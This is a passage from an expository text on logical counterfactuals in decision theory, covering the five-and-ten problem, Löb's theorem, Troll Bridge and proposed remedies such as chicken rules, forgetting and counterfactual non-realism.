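The "if" in these proofs is the material conditional. Antecedent strengthening is valid for it, so there are no Sobel sequences of provable implications. But a material conditional is also true whenever its antecedent is false. If PA proves that a program will not select a policy, it also proves that selecting the policy would lead to any given outcome. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always outputs "Low", where "High", "Medium" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not output "Medium", so it proves that if the program output "Medium", the outcome would be worth 3. The procedure may therefore identify "Medium" as the best policy for this program.

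### The five-and-ten problem

This becomes more serious when an agent reasons about itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to describing good reasoning for agents that are part of their environment, notes that such agents must reason about themselves as just another physical system. Suppose that an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and that it knows its own code. The code is as follows:

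- Look for a proof in PA of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y.
- If there is such a proof, take the $5. Otherwise, take the $10.

This seems a reasonable way to make sure of getting the larger amount. But consider the statement S: "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent can reason as follows:

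1. Suppose that PA proves S. Since 5 is greater than 0, my code tells me to take the $5.
2. If I take the $5, I get $5. So the first half of S is true.
3. I do not take the $10. So the second half of S is true too, because its antecedent is false.
4. Therefore, if PA proves S, S is true.

PA can prove the conclusion of this argument, since it follows from the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true", then PA proves S. So PA proves S, and the agent takes the $5.

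This reasoning is valid, and S is true because the agent does not take the $10. The mistake is to use S to choose. If the agent took the $10, it would get $10. To evaluate that counterfactual, we consider a world where the agent does not take the $5. But a proof keeps every established fact about the agent and adds "I take the $10", which produces a contradiction. Keeping all those facts is an extreme form of the rule that one should suppose an act together with everything one knows.

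Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids this trap because it looks for the best outcome it can prove. PA easily proves that taking the $10 yields $10, so the procedure selects the $10 whatever else PA proves. They give a general argument, due to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, that the procedure is safe when it reasons about itself. Suppose PA proved that the procedure would not select some policy. PA would then prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, so the procedure would select that policy, contradicting the first proof. This cannot happen if PA is consistent.

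Another solution is to add a rule that if the agent ever proves that it will not perform an act, it performs that act immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". If PA is consistent, the agent can then never prove in advance that it will not take the $10, so it cannot derive false promises or threats from such a proof.

Both solutions keep the agent ignorant of its own choice. Neither gives a satisfactory meaning to "if the agent took the $10" once someone knows that it will take the $5. The program that always outputs "Low" remains a problem because an outside observer knows what it will output.

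### Troll Bridge

In Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem, an agent reasons badly despite using one of these safeguards. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, the explosion −10, and staying put 0. In a simple version, the agent crosses if and only if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10".

Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can prove T as follows:

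1. Suppose that PA proves T and that the agent crosses.
2. Since the agent crosses, PA must also prove that if it crosses, it gets 10.
3. PA can check that this proof exists and that the agent's code therefore makes it cross. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA therefore proves that the agent gets both −10 and 10, which means that PA is inconsistent. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
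5. Hence, if PA proves T, T is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T.

If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the agent stays where it is even though the bridge would have been safe. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so an agent that insists on proof could never be sure that the bridge would hold. That gives it some excuse for staying, but it goes further and concludes that crossing would cause an explosion, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

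The problem also affects agents that weigh probabilities. Suppose an agent has zero credence in anything PA refutes. It normally chooses the act with the higher expected utility conditional on performing it, and stays put if there is a tie. But if its credence that it will cross is zero, it plays chicken and crosses. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it is playing chicken. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. Then crossing has a lower expected utility than staying, so if the agent crosses, it must be playing chicken, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent therefore stays, even if an explosion would lower its utility by only a millionth of a unit and a safe crossing would raise it by 10.

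This resembles the mistake of refusing a harmless food because eating it is a sign of illness. The agent treats crossing as evidence that its own reasoning is faulty. If it held fixed everything that does not depend on its choice, including the consistency of arithmetic, it would cross.

### Proposed remedies

The agent could have separate credences about what *would* follow from its acts, which need not match everything it can prove about them. It could then prove T and still expect to cross safely, so the argument would fail because a proof of T would no longer stop it from crossing. But such credences need some constraints, or the agent could believe anything about the acts it does not perform. On one proposal, they should agree with its ordinary conditional credences in its actual state of belief, but may differ in states of belief that it only imagines during a proof. This would let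 the agent cross, but causal decision theorists would object that these credences lead to the same choice as evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris Leong, 2019) proposes that the agent temporarily forget some of what it knows. In the five-and-ten problem, it could forget everything about its decision procedure except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Every value of p is then consistent with what it remembers, and it can see that p = 0 is best. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, it would forget that the box is full.

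Forgetting is a natural way to avoid impossible antecedents, since it removes the facts that conflict with them. But the agent still has to know how much to forget, as another of Leong's examples shows. Suppose you could choose between $1,000 and $2,000 after taking one box, and between $0 and $10 million after taking both. If you forget that you prefer more money to less, you can no longer predict your later choice. Leong recommends choosing a policy for all these decisions together. For an agent like Procrastinate, however, this would assume that he can settle his later choices now.

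Jessica Taylor has described a more radical response, counterfactual non-realism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Before the agent acts, it does not know what it will do, so it can choose an act using material conditionals about each option. Once it knows what it did, the conditionals about the other acts are all trivially true and no longer useful.

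Non-realism removes the need to say which impossible world is closest, but it has two serious problems. An agent can still go wrong if it proves too early what it will do, as in the five-and-ten problem. Non-realism also makes it hard to say that someone else chose badly. An observer who knows that the agent took the $5 cannot use a trivially true conditional to explain why it should have taken the $10, although that criticism is surely sensible.

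Taylor later came to prefer the view that an agent that acted differently would have had different code. This antecedent is possible, but it requires backtracking. If the agent's code were different, its programmers must have written it differently, and they may have had a reason to. The most likely world where a well-designed agent takes the $5 might be one where the $5 bill is worth more. The agent therefore needs to know which facts about its history and surroundings to hold fixed when it supposes that its code was different.

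More recent work has moved from proofs to probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) studies when an agent would keep its own properties over time, for example if it could rewrite its code. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. The paper sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. Probabilities can remove the need for proof, but the second version of Troll Bridge shows that they do not by themselves give an agent sensible beliefs about the actions it will not take.
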